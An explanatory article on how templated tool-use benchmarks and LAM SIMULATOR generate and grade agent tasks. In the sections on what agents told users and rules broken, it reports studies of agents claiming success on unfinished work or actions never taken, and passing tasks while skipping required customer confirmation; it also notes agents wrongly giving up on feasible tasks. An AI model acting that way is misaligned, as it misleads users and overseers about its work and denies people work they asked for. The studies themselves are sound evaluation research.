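Without the sentence about saving money, the customer could reasonably choose either option, so the task would have two correct final states. To remove such gaps, Yao and colleagues worked by trial and error, writing an instruction, running an agent on it, reading the conversation and revising the wording. They then ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the ones it rarely or never passed. Even so, a later review of 40 failed runs traced 4 to a typo or ambiguity in the instruction.

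Automatic grading made it practical to repeat tasks, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which measures consistency as the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent with 6 successes in 8 trials has an estimated pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

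| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the correct result | What the grader examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 from 241 templates | people, for each instance | the answer, or selected content on the site |
| WorkBench | 690 from 69 templates | a function for each template | all five databases |
| AndroidWorld | 116 templates, new values for each seed | a check that receives the values | the phone's stored data, the screen or the answer |
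| AppWorld | 750 from 250 templates | tests and a separate solution | changes in the apps' data, and the answer |
| τ-bench | 165 written singly | the replayed correct calls | the whole database and required text in messages |

### Requests that change nothing

WorkBench leaves out pure look-up tasks, which a state check cannot grade, and Styles and colleagues list the omission as a limitation.

The other benchmarks add answer match. AndroidWorld has an `answer` action for this. AppWorld's tests check the agent's answer as well as the data. This matters because 37 of the 244 scenarios only read data, by Lia and Roy Dipta's count. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), which adds new tasks in AndroidWorld's format, applies a state check and then an answer check when the agent has to both change something and report on it. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) instead sorts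 its templates into action tasks and information-retrieval tasks.

WebArena also includes questions that have no answer. One asks for a shop's telephone number, which the site doesn't give, and the correct response is that the task is impossible. An agent that gives up too easily can pass these tasks, so they are informative only alongside feasible ones. When instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

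### What the agent told the user

An agent can make the right change but describe it wrongly. It might return the water bottle but promise the customer the wrong refund. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that measures based only on the task don't detect when the database is correct but the user is misinformed.

τ-bench's required text covers part of this gap. An agent that never mentions 54.04 to Mei Davis fails, but one that gives both figures and swaps their meanings passes, because the grader only looks for the characters. Not every task has required text either. *A Matter of TASTE* notes that, in practice, the extra checks on communication do not count towards the main score in most tasks.

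Lia and Roy Dipta compared agents' reports with what they had actually done. They ran 16 models on AppWorld tasks and added a program that reads the agent's messages, the log of its calls and the final data. On average, it flagged 27.4% of runs on ordinary tasks because the agent reported success on unfinished work or claimed an action it had never taken. Many of these runs would have failed the state check anyway, but a failed state check doesn't show whether the agent admitted the problem or hid it. Users need to know this to decide whether to review the work.

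### Rules broken on the way to a correct result

Checking the final database catches some broken rules. If a τ-bench agent gives an airline passenger too many free bags, the reservation is wrong and the run fails. But τ-bench's policies also require the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before processing a return, and the final database is the same whether or not the agent asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that full marks may be necessary but not sufficient for success. *Beyond Task Completion* uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that passes even though the agent broke a rule.

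*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that 48 of them (83%) broke at least one rule of procedure. The share with a serious violation is probably much lower, since one of the rules forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same message. The model broke that rule in 128 of 140 runs, but few customers would mind.

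In the original τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues also ran the tasks with the written policy removed from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. Most of its successes on the shop tasks therefore didn't require knowing the written rules, so the shop score was weak evidence that the agent could follow a policy.

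One remedy is to build the rule into the tool. τ-bench's exchange tool returns an error if the order has not arrived, so no agent can break that rule, but the test no longer measures whether the agent would have followed it. Another remedy is to grade events during the run as well as the final data. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the benchmark ToolSandbox checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events. *CXBench* (2026) evaluates process separately from outcome. It also describes SOPBench, a benchmark in which programs check whether each action was allowed and whether the agent completed the procedure.

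If an evaluator prescribes too many steps, these checks have the same problem as path match. A short list of required and forbidden events, such as "the customer confirmed before the return", gives the agent more freedom than a full sequence of calls.

### Several correct results

WorkBench and τ-bench avoid open-ended requests, such as the earlier example of booking half an hour with someone this week, by adding detail until only one result is right. WorkBench's users ask for the earliest free slot and dictate meeting titles and email text. This makes grading simple, but real users often leave such choices to the agent, and the tests barely measure how well it makes them.

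AppWorld and WebArena can accept more than one result because their checks specify conditions the result must meet rather than the entire result. A test for the booking could accept any half-hour this week when both people are free. The evaluator then has to write a separate check that nothing else changed (the frame condition), or an agent could book three such meetings and pass.

Sometimes the user forgets to include details, and a good assistant would ask for them. Chen and colleagues adapted AppWorld to test this. In one task, the user wants to attach a note about workouts to an email, but there are two such notes. A language model plays the user and can tell the agent which one is meant. The grader runs the usual tests on the data and also checks that the agent asked the necessary question, so an agent that guesses the right note without asking fails.

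The 516 tasks also include requests that turn out to be impossible and purchases that need approval. An agent running GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks. It completed 78.1% when its instructions included the user's answers from the start, although that figure is based only on the state tests, not the check on questions. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding out what the user wanted, which a template with a single correct result doesn't test.

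## 2025: LAM SIMULATOR lets a language model fill the blanks

In the 2024 benchmarks, people or ordinary programs chose the values for each template. In June 2025, Hoang and colleagues at Salesforce used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to fill the placeholders in LAM SIMULATOR. People write its query templates and solution paths.

LAM SIMULATOR also differs in purpose from WorkBench and AppWorld, which test agents. It produces data for training them. "LAM" stands for large action model, a language model optimised for using tools. Training such a model takes many records of tasks done correctly. LAM SIMULATOR has an agent attempt templated tasks, throws away the attempts whose final answer doesn't match the answer key, and trains the agent's model on the rest.

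### The film example, step by step

Hoang and colleagues publish the code for one template, which is about films.

1. A person writes the template. It begins "I've been looking up {movie_detail} about the movie {movie_name}." A second sentence adds a "fun fact", that the film's set "was built inside a massive warehouse to create a surreal atmosphere".
2. The person describes each placeholder. Both are text. One is the name of the movie to search for, and the other is the detail to search for.
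3. GPT-4o reads the template and descriptions and proposes values, here "The Dark Knight" and "genres".
4. A program inserts them, so the request begins "I've been looking up genres about the movie The Dark Knight."
5. GPT-4o can then reword the whole request for variety. This step is optional.
6. A program runs the solution path to get the answer key.

The path has two calls:

```
get_search_movie_for_movie_tools(movie_name = null)
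get_movie_details_for_movie_tools(id = null)
```

Each `null` marks an argument that the program has to find. As in the calendar example, the first call takes its argument from a placeholder, here filled with "The Dark Knight", and the second uses the identifier that the first returned, so the same two lines work for any film that GPT-4o proposes.

### A hidden path and substitute tools

The agent never sees the path. It gets the request and five tools:

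- `search_movie_for_imdb`
- `get_movie_details_for_movie_tools`
- `get_movie_production_companies_for_movie_tools`
- `get_current_temp_for_weather_tools`
- `Finish`, which submits the final answer

Another film search tool replaces the one from the solution path. It does a similar job but works differently. The weather and production-company tools are distractions.

An agent given only the tools in the solution path would have little to work out and would mostly copy one sequence. Hoang and colleagues want it to explore and find other routes to the answer. A recording of the solution path contains no mistakes, and they also want the records to include mistakes that the agent went on to correct, because a model can learn from these how to recover from an error.

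Substitution carries its own risks. If the substitute search returns identifiers from a different catalogue, the details tool can't use them. If two sources disagree about a film's genres, an agent can accurately report the genres from one and still fail to match the answer key. Running the solution path won't reveal either problem because it doesn't use the substitute, so someone has to complete the task with the agent's own tools.

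A program called the action handler checks that it can parse each call the agent makes, that the tool exists and that the arguments are acceptable. When a call fails, the handler records the error and returns the error message so that the agent can try again.

The filter uses that record to decide which attempts enter the training data. It keeps an attempt only if the final answer matches the answer key string exactly and the agent corrected any error in its next call. It therefore rejects an attempt in which the agent needed two tries to fix a bad argument, even if the answer was right.

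### What is wrong with the film task

Templated grading relies on assumptions about the wording, the value and the comparison. As a test item, the film task has problems with all three.

The user mentions looking something up and shares a piece of trivia but never asks a question, so a sensible assistant might well ask what they want to know. This breaks the first assumption. GPT-4o could turn the statement into a question when it rewords the request, but it would be guessing what the template's writer meant.

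The published path also doesn't use {movie_detail}. It ends by returning the film's details, which are the same whether the user asks about genres or running time, so a further step has to pick out the requested detail before there is an answer to compare.

The second assumption fails for some values. {movie_detail} has no list of permitted values, so GPT-4o could propose "filming locations" for a tool that doesn't store them. A title can also match more than one film, as *Dune* matches both the 1984 and 2021 films. The published path has no check like CLEVR's `unique` function to stop it when a search returns several identifiers.

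The fun fact has the same kind of problem, because the template asserts it about whatever film GPT-4o picks, and it isn't true of every film. If GPT-4o picks *Finding Nemo*, which is computer-animated, the user describes a set that was never built. Even if the fun fact is a deliberate distraction that doesn't affect the answer key, an agent that politely corrects the user would fail a strict comparison because of the extra words, and the filter would keep agents that let the false claim pass.

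The comparison with the answer key can fail a correct answer. If the key is "Action, Crime, Drama", an agent fails if it answers "crime, action and drama" or puts the same genres in a full sentence. The template specifies no format. The agent's general instructions don't make clear which format to use, because they require strict adherence to a response format but also require the answer to "contain enough information to show to the user".

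Research on other graders suggests that such rejections are common. *General-Reasoner* (2025) ran a rule-based mathematics checker on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The checker passed 22.2% of them and did worst on free text and lists, and a list of genres would fall in that group. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example of a rejected answer that differs from the reference answer only in the spacing of "f(x)=2x". *AgentRewardBench* (2025) examined agents that use websites and found that the benchmarks' own programs passed 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. In one wrongly failed run, the answer had to be exactly "Acadia National Park". None of these figures is an estimate for LAM SIMULATOR, whose answers differ from template to template.

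Computing answers by program ensures that the same path on the same data gives the same answer, which is a weaker property than the accuracy Hoang and colleagues claim for it. This illustrative template is only one of 30 for ToolBench, though, so it doesn't show how many of the others have similar faults.

### CRMArena, where the answers are identifiers

String matching is much safer when a correct answer can be written in only one way, as in LAM SIMULATOR's second set of tasks. These tasks come from *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Salesforce benchmark built around customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers, orders and support cases.

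Huang and colleagues invented a shoe company and had GPT-4o generate its data, including 2,071 orders and 977 support cases over four years. They loaded the data into a real Salesforce system. The benchmark has nine types of task, with 130 tasks of each. Eight of the types come from 14 templates, and a language model wrote the questions for the ninth, which is about help articles. In one template, the agent must find the employee who "managed more than [NCASES] cases" in a given period and took the longest, or the shortest, time over them. The correct answer is the employee's identifier, such as 005Ws000001xYl3IAE, and the agent is instructed to submit only that.

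The functions that compute the answer keys can use hidden variables that the agent can't see, because the live system doesn't contain them. GPT-4o used these variables to generate the company, and they include which problems each employee has the skill to solve. For a task about whether an employee broke company policy in a chat, the function can look up the violation, while the agent has to read the chat and compare it with the policy. The agent can solve such a task only if the visible records are enough to reach the same conclusion, but the function returns a key even when they aren't.

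CRMArena handles empty results better than the calendar example did. In five of its task types, 30% of the questions have no answer, and the agent should submit "None". As with WebArena's impossible tasks, an agent that gives up easily scores well on these. When GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, wrote its own database queries, it scored 36.9% on the questions about handling time and 97.4% on the unanswerable ones among them. These percentages imply that it correctly answered 38 of the 39 unanswerable questions but only about 10 of the 91 that had an answer.

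Rewording causes trouble here too. In one of Huang and colleagues' published examples, the filled-in question is about the most common issue with a yoga mat in the second quarter of 2023, but the reworded version is about the second quarter of 2021. If this error is in the benchmark and not just in the paper, the answer key is for a different question from the one the agent receives. A program could check that rewording preserves the year, but it would need some care with values like "Q2", which can correctly become "the second quarter".

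Ten people who use Salesforce daily each worked on five of the tasks, and nine rated the simulated company realistic or very realistic. The paper reports their ratings but not how often their answers matched the answer keys, which would have been more useful to anyone relying on the scores.

### Training on the filtered attempts

Hoang and colleagues ran LAM SIMULATOR on two collections of tasks. For ToolBench, the large collection of online interfaces from 2023, they wrote 30 templates, which produced 400 instances. They computed the keys with 57 tools of their own, so that an outside service going offline couldn't disturb them. For CRMArena they generated another 400 instances from four of its task types:

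- assigning a new case to the best employee
- finding the employee who handles cases fastest or slowest
- finding the month with unusually many cases about a product
- finding the states where the company closes cases fastest

Each model attempted the instances repeatedly until 500 attempts had passed the filter, and then trained on those 500. Collecting attempts this way probably favours easy tasks, since a model passes those more often.

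The CRMArena test used 130 new tasks of each trained type and 130 of each of two types absent from training. The two untrained types are finding who transferred cases to colleagues most or least often and finding the most common issue with a product. The table groups the scores that Hoang and colleagues report, with an average for each group.

| Model and training data | Four trained types | Two unseen types | All six |
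|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 48.7% | 89.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o, templated tasks, program as filter | 83.5% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o, templated tasks, model judge as filter | 70.0% | 90.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o, model-written tasks, model judge as filter | 41.3% | 81.2% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no extra training | 8.3% | 35.4% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, templated tasks, program as filter | 55.6% | 92.3% | 67.8% |
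| GPT-4o-mini, templated tasks, model judge as filter | 30.0% | 76.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, model-written tasks, model judge as filter | 22.7% | 24.2% | 23.2% |

One figure here differs from the published one. Hoang and colleagues report 8.0% for untrained GPT-4o-mini on assigning cases, which makes its overall score 18.5%. CRMArena's own results list 0.8% for the same model, and the other five scores are identical, so 8.0% is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point. GPT-4o's untrained scores also match CRMArena's on all six types. Hoang and colleagues probably copied both rows instead of running the models again. If so, the gains could be partly due to a changed set-up.

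GPT-4o's overall score rose from 62.3% to 86.4%, almost entirely because of the trained types, where it gained about 35 points. It gained about 3 points on the unseen types, where it had little room to improve, having already scored 97.7% on the most common issue. GPT-4o-mini had much more room, and rose from 10.8% to 87.7% on transfers and from 60.0% to 96.9% on common issues.

GPT-4o-mini did carry its training over to new tasks, but those tasks were similar to the ones it had trained on. CRMArena's three templates for transfer questions are its three handle-time templates with "transfer counts" in place of "handle time". A model that has learned to select the period, find the employees with enough cases and pick the highest or lowest value only has to change the measure. It does have to call a tool it hasn't practised with, since Hoang and colleagues held back 10 of the 25 tools during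 training. The common-issue questions are less like the training data, though they also involve finding a product's cases and counting them.

ToolBench is a harder test of this because its requests don't come from LAM SIMULATOR's templates. All five models that Hoang and colleagues trained improved on its 600 test requests. Mixtral, an open model, rose from 11.7% to 31.0%. The other four gained between 2 and 6 points, with GPT-4o rising from 47.4% to 51.5%. Mixtral's gain is too large to be explained by the instability of ToolBench's model judge, but the smaller gains are less certain.

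Hoang and colleagues also measured errors without using the judge. They took 200 points partway through ToolBench tasks, had models make the next call, and counted the errors with the action handler. Training cut the total from 105 to 41 for the small model xLAM-7B, and from 76 to 50 for a larger xLAM model. Most of the improvement was in malformed calls and wrong arguments. This is good evidence that the models learned to call tools properly, which is a narrower skill than completing tasks.

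### A program or a model as the filter

For each model, the middle rows of the table compare two ways of choosing training data. With the same templated tasks, GPT-4o reached 86.4% when a program compared answers with the key and 76.8% when a model judge decided which attempts to keep. The gap for GPT-4o-mini was 22 points.

Training on poorly filtered attempts can make a model much worse at assigning cases. GPT-4o scored 60.0% on these tasks without training, 67.7% after training on attempts that the program had passed, and 28.5% after training on attempts that the judge had passed. The correct employee depends first on experience with the issue, then on experience with the product, and then on current workload. A wrong employee identifier looks just like a right one, so the judge would have to redo the work to catch an error, and it probably passed many wrong answers.

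GPT-4o's score fell another 22 points when models wrote the tasks as well. This drop is weaker evidence for templates than it looks, because the templated training tasks are of the same types as the test tasks, while model-written tasks need not be. Some of the 22 points must reflect practice on the right kind of question, and the experiment doesn't measure how many.

Hoang and colleagues also tried selecting training data without comparing answers with the key. On the ToolBench requests with unfamiliar tools from unfamiliar categories, Mixtral scored 16.0% before training. It scored 38.5% after training with the full filter, and 19.0% when attempts could enter the training data regardless of their answers. Practice in calling tools therefore helped little unless the attempts were successful. Turning off the action handler also lowered the scores.

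Other studies have found both larger and smaller effects from filtering. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), training GLM-4.6 on unfiltered attempts lowered its average score from 0.405 to 0.205, while training on filtered attempts raised it to 0.421. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studied programming agents, choosing the highest-quality attempts instead of random ones made no significant difference with 500 examples and a modest difference with 2,000. That study measured how well the model predicted further records, not how many tasks it completed, so it doesn't directly contradict the ToolBench result.

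A program makes a good filter because it errs by rejecting correct attempts, which the trainer can replace, rather than by accepting wrong ones, which would teach the model mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders used in training, reports that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a rule-based checker also rejected between 8% and 22% of correct answers, depending on the problems, but every answer it accepted was correct.

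Recent judges are better than the ones in this experiment, which were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. *AgentRewardBench* found in 2025 that no judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures. In the same month, *An Illusion of Progress?* described a more carefully built judge whose precision was comparable to that of rule-based grading, though it rejected many good runs. In 2026, *Simulate to Generalize*, by Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each attempt three times and kept those that passed at least twice. Human reviewers disagreed with 8 of the 100 acceptances and 2 of the 100 rejections they checked.

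A judge of that quality would probably close some of the gap that Hoang and colleagues measured. It would also save a lot of work by removing the need for a solution path. Lee and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools themselves, covering 1,062 invented interfaces, far more than anyone would want to write paths for by hand. But the people checking that judge read the same records it did, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than a match with a computed answer, especially for tasks like assigning cases, where mistakes are hard to see.

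### Good training data can come from a bad test

The experiments show that LAM SIMULATOR's tasks make useful training data. Models that trained on their own filtered attempts improved, the filter mattered, and at least one weak model improved a good deal on requests unlike those it had practised on. The experiments don't show that the tasks measure agents well, because faults that would ruin a test can go unnoticed in training.

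Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks correctly, and strict string matching rejects half of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones. The 40 attempts that remain are all correct, so a model can learn from them. But if the same tasks and grader are used as a test, the agent scores 40%. An equally capable agent whose answers happen to match the key's wording scores 80%, and the evaluator concludes that it is twice as good.

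The same applies to broken tasks. If a request is impossible or its answer key is wrong, few attempts will pass, so few examples of the task will reach the training data. In a test, the task still counts toward the total, and every agent loses the mark. The rise from 62.3% to 86.4% could therefore have occurred whether many of the 400 tasks were broken or none were.

Showing how well these tasks measure an agent's ability would take other work, such as having people attempt a sample of them, having experts check the grader's verdicts, or comparing scores on these instances with success elsewhere. LAM SIMULATOR reports no such checks, but it didn't need to, because it never presents its 400 instances as a benchmark. Its scores come from ToolBench and CRMArena, and the CRMArena scores depend on that benchmark's own templates and answer keys, so any faults in those would affect the scores.

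Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that LAM SIMULATOR's predefined tasks and tools may not suit less structured settings, and they leave ambiguous or incomplete requests to future work. A fixed solution path largely rules out such requests because it needs every value before it can run. An agent trained only on tasks with fixed solution paths never practises asking the user for a missing detail.

That skill matters in customer service, and newer CRM benchmarks test for it. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), leading agents completed around 58% of tasks when the request came in a single message, but about 35% when they had to gather information over a conversation. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) moves further from single questions with single answers. All 555 of its tasks run over several turns and involve records the agent can change, and it assesses the agent's steps and compliance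 with policy as well as the outcome.

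## How the choice of values changes what a task tests

LAM SIMULATOR's film template would test something different if its titles came from another source, even with the same solution path. Hoang and colleagues had GPT-4o propose the titles, but a program could have drawn them from a film database or picked them with a random number generator. The source affects how many tasks are possible, how many repeat each other, and how many an agent can answer without using a tool.

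### Three sources of values

A language model can fill a blank such as {movie_name} from a description alone, without seeing a catalogue. It can also choose values that suit the sentence and each other, so the request reads like something a person would write. But nothing ensures that these values exist in the data. The model may also refuse to name real things. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) met such refusals in *Seal-Tools* when they had ChatGPT generate thousands of tools with example values, and they avoided them by asking it to "make up" values. A made-up value is harmless if the tool accepts any text, but a search for a made-up film finds nothing.

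Sampling rows from the data guarantees that the value exists. ToolQA took its airports and dates from the flight records, so every question was about at least one real flight. But common entities come up more often. If 300 of 1,000 flights leave from Atlanta and 2 leave from Fargo, sampling rows will pick Atlanta 150 times as often. Sampling from the list of distinct airports gives each the same chance, but then small airports dominate the test. Either method is acceptable, but the evaluator should choose deliberately. Rows can also hold values in a form that no user would type, such as ToolQA's 2143.0 for 21:43.

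AndroidWorld generates task values randomly from a seed, which makes a run reproducible, and a new seed gives tasks that no agent has seen before. This method works well for amounts, dates and phone numbers. Random values usually match nothing in the data, so the benchmark has to add them. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, AndroidWorld's set-up clears databases and inserts the entities a task needs. Evaluators can't do this on a live service.

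### How narrowly language models choose

In *SimpleStrat*, a project on making model output more varied, a model asked to play rock-paper-scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. Models also concentrate on a few values when they fill in the blanks in a template, even though those blanks have many more than three acceptable values.

The closest evidence for a blank like {movie_name} comes from requests about famous people. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked ten models for things like a short story about a well-known chemist. In ten attempts at the same request, a model produced between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average. Together, the ten models named only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession, and the physicist they named most often was Einstein.

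Models also repeat the names they invent. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Under ordinary prompting, more than a fifth of a model's named characters shared its most common name, often Elara or Elias.

The best-known study of such repetition is probably *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times each, and converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between two lists is 1 for identical responses and between 0.1 and 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

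In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are a weak baseline. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and the paper reports that 20% to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. This is a good objection to the similarity figures, but a weaker one to the claim that models repeat their choices, because the researchers also found repetition when they looked at content directly. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. That count is more relevant than the similarity scores to someone filling a blank.

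Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in tool calls. When they gave ChatGPT only the descriptions of tools, it filled the arguments with general and repetitive values, some of which did not appear in the request. To fix this, they had it write example values along with each tool, such as "Beijing, London, New York" for a location, and then drew on those examples. They used rules instead of a model for phone numbers and email addresses.

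Repetition is milder in some collections. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports on 108,579 names in templated prompts for safety training, in more than 30 languages. The most common, Elena, filled only 2.72% of the blanks, and 17,156 names appeared exactly once. The paper describes the repetition as real but limited, and says it is unlikely to matter there because a prompt is just as harmful whatever the character's name. In a test of tool use, however, the value often determines the answer.

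### The effective number of values

Counting distinct values overstates variety when some are much more common than others. A better measure is the effective number of values,

*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₘ²),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of instances that use value *i*, and *m* is the number of distinct values. The sum of squares is the probability that two instances picked at random use the same value. If all *m* values are equally common, *N* equals *m*.

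Suppose a model fills {movie_name} with *The Dark Knight* 40% of the time and with each of twelve other titles 5% of the time. The squared shares add up to 0.40² + 12 × 0.05² = 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19, so *N* is about 5.3. The 13 titles therefore give the test about as much variety as five equally common titles would.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues use the same sum of squares, with a small correction for sample size. In their baseline stories, two characters from the same model shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, equivalent to about 14 equally common names. Schaeffer and colleagues use a version based on entropy, which gives more weight to rare values. The entropy version would give 8.7 for the film titles, so effective numbers from different studies are comparable only if they use the same formula.

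Training may explain why models concentrate so heavily. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate model responses prefer familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, and the more predictable response tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. If a model trains on such ratings, then among equally good answers its new probabilities are proportional to

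*p*^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β,

where *p* is the probability before this training, α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already common.

The effect can be large. If the film titles above are the model's choices before this training and γ is 2, *The Dark Knight* goes from 8 to 64 times as likely as each of the others. Its share rises from 40% to 84%, and the effective number of titles falls from 5.3 to 1.4.

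### What repeated and famous values do to a score

If 100 instances are distributed like the film titles, 40 are about *The Dark Knight*. If the agent's search tool returns the wrong record for that film, this one fault lowers the agent's score by up to 40 points. If the film is unusually easy to find, the score is too high by a similar amount. Changing {movie_detail} from "genres" to "running time" makes the requests look different, but the agent still has to find the same film.

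An agent can also pass a task about a famous film by answering from memory. The films that a model proposes first are the ones that people write about most, so the agent's own model probably learned their genres in training. ToolQA uses data that models were unlikely to have memorised, and an evaluator who lets a model pick well-known entities loses that protection.

Values from a language model might also favour that model or its relatives. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found, mainly in tests on machine translation, that whole benchmarks written by a model favoured that model. Part of the advantage came from the model writing the test inputs and part from it grading the results. More varied inputs reduced the advantage but did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) also measures this kind of bias, but finds that some models do worse on model-written benchmarks.

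Neither study isolates the effect of the values in a template, and no published test seems to. The effect is probably smaller for values alone, because people write the sentence and a program grades the answer, which leaves little room for the model's style to affect the task. The model could still choose entities it has more information about. But if different models choose the same famous entities, as the work on physicists suggests, this would raise every model's score and hardly change the ranking. An evaluator could check by filling the same templates with values from two unrelated models and seeing whether each agent does better on its own model's values.

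### Getting more variety from a model

When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid clichéd names, names repeated about as often as before. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced repetition, but other names became common in place of some of the banned ones. Gemma, for instance, used "Hemlock" 44 times. The ban also led models to invent more names. In the English stories, the share of characters with a first name found in official records fell from 52% to 20%. That would be a serious problem for a template whose values must exist in a database.

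Asking for many values at once works better. In Verbalized Sampling, the model gives several answers with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 correct answers. Models that gave one answer at a time kept naming states like California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling they covered more of the correct answers, and nearly all their answers were still correct.

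The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed. GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

To choose film titles for a template, an evaluator can ask a model once for several hundred, have a program delete any that aren't in the catalogue, and draw from the rest with a seeded random generator. The titles will sound natural and exist in the data, and the seed makes the selection reproducible. Drawing without replacement prevents any title from appearing too often. If the list leans towards recent Hollywood films, the program can draw equal numbers from each decade or country.

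Asking a model for one new value at a time and telling it to exclude earlier answers is less dependable. Kirsten and colleagues found that this produced more names than repeating the request, but 22% of the rounds added no new valid name, mostly because the model repeated one it had been told to exclude. A program therefore has to enforce the exclusion. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models propose five sets of names for each story, and a program looked for a set in which every name had a share below 2% in that model's earlier output. This cut the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%, but required generating about 3.3 times as much text as usual.

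Removing duplicates is a sensible last step. Comparing titles as strings would miss that "Dark Knight" and "The Dark Knight (2008)" are the same film, so it is better to compare the identifiers that the first call in the solution path returns for each title. Two instances are duplicates if they have the same identifier and ask for the same detail.

### Dropping tasks that a model can solve without tools

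An evaluator can deal with famous entities by running every instance on a model without tools and discarding the instances it answers correctly. Models differ in which facts they have memorized, so it is safer to use several, including the ones under test.

Filtering out tasks that a model can answer without tools can raise the share of tasks with wrong answer keys. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks have wrong keys, and a model without tools correctly answers 50 of the other 90. Discarding those 50 leaves 40 good tasks and all 10 bad ones, because an answer from memory will almost never match a wrong key. The share of bad tasks rises from 10% to 20%. Someone should therefore check the keys after filtering as well as before.

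### DigiWorld's three automatic checks

A varied set of values can still produce impossible tasks, and there are soon too many combinations for people to inspect. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* introduces DigiWorld, a benchmark with 15 simulated phone apps, each with about ten versions of its stored data, called profiles. The benchmark's 387 templates yield more than 3.2 million configurations when combined with different values, visual themes and starting screens. Three checks run before any agent is tested.

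Some tasks need extra records in the app, and these must fit the data already there. A record for the smart-home app can contain the placeholder {{first_room_id}}, which a program replaces with the identifier of a room in the chosen profile. Without this step, a new lamp could belong to a room that doesn't exist.

The program keeps a task only if it is feasible for the given profile. For the template "Send $<amount> to <recipient>", it checks that the wallet holds at least the amount, so it keeps a request to send $200 for a profile with $500 and excludes it for one with $150. Other rules require a minimum number of records, such as two completed transactions, or a maximum, such as fewer than three saved addresses when the task is to add another. The program also derives some rules itself. For example, if a task uses {{first_room_id}}, the profile must contain at least one room.

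To filter out trivial tasks, the program runs the grader on the starting data before an agent acts. If the data already passes, the program drops that combination of values. This would catch a request to save an address that the user has already saved.

The triviality check would delete every task that is meant to end with no change, such as some of WorkBench's, so it would need an exception for them. It also can't detect questions that a model can answer from memory. Finding those requires running the model without tools.

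In the calendar example from the start, a feasibility rule requiring at least one upcoming event with {person} would remove Chen Wei, who has none. Ben Okafor would pass all three checks because his hiring panel exists, the solution path returns its start time, and the task isn't already done. But the user declined that event, so the path doesn't compute what the request asks for. The checks miss this because they test whether a value fits the data and don't compare the request's wording with the path.

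### When rewording changes the question

Rewording is the other step where a language model can alter a task, because the answer key stays the same however the wording changes. A program can catch a changed value, such as the wrong year in the CRMArena example.

Changes to the words around a value are harder to catch. Suppose a template asks, "How many of my meetings today are longer than {n} minutes?" With {n} set to 30 and meetings of 20, 30 and 60 minutes, the expected answer is 1. A model might reword the request as "How many of my meetings today last half an hour or more?" The value is the same, but the correct answer is now 2, and an agent that gives it fails because the test still expects 1.

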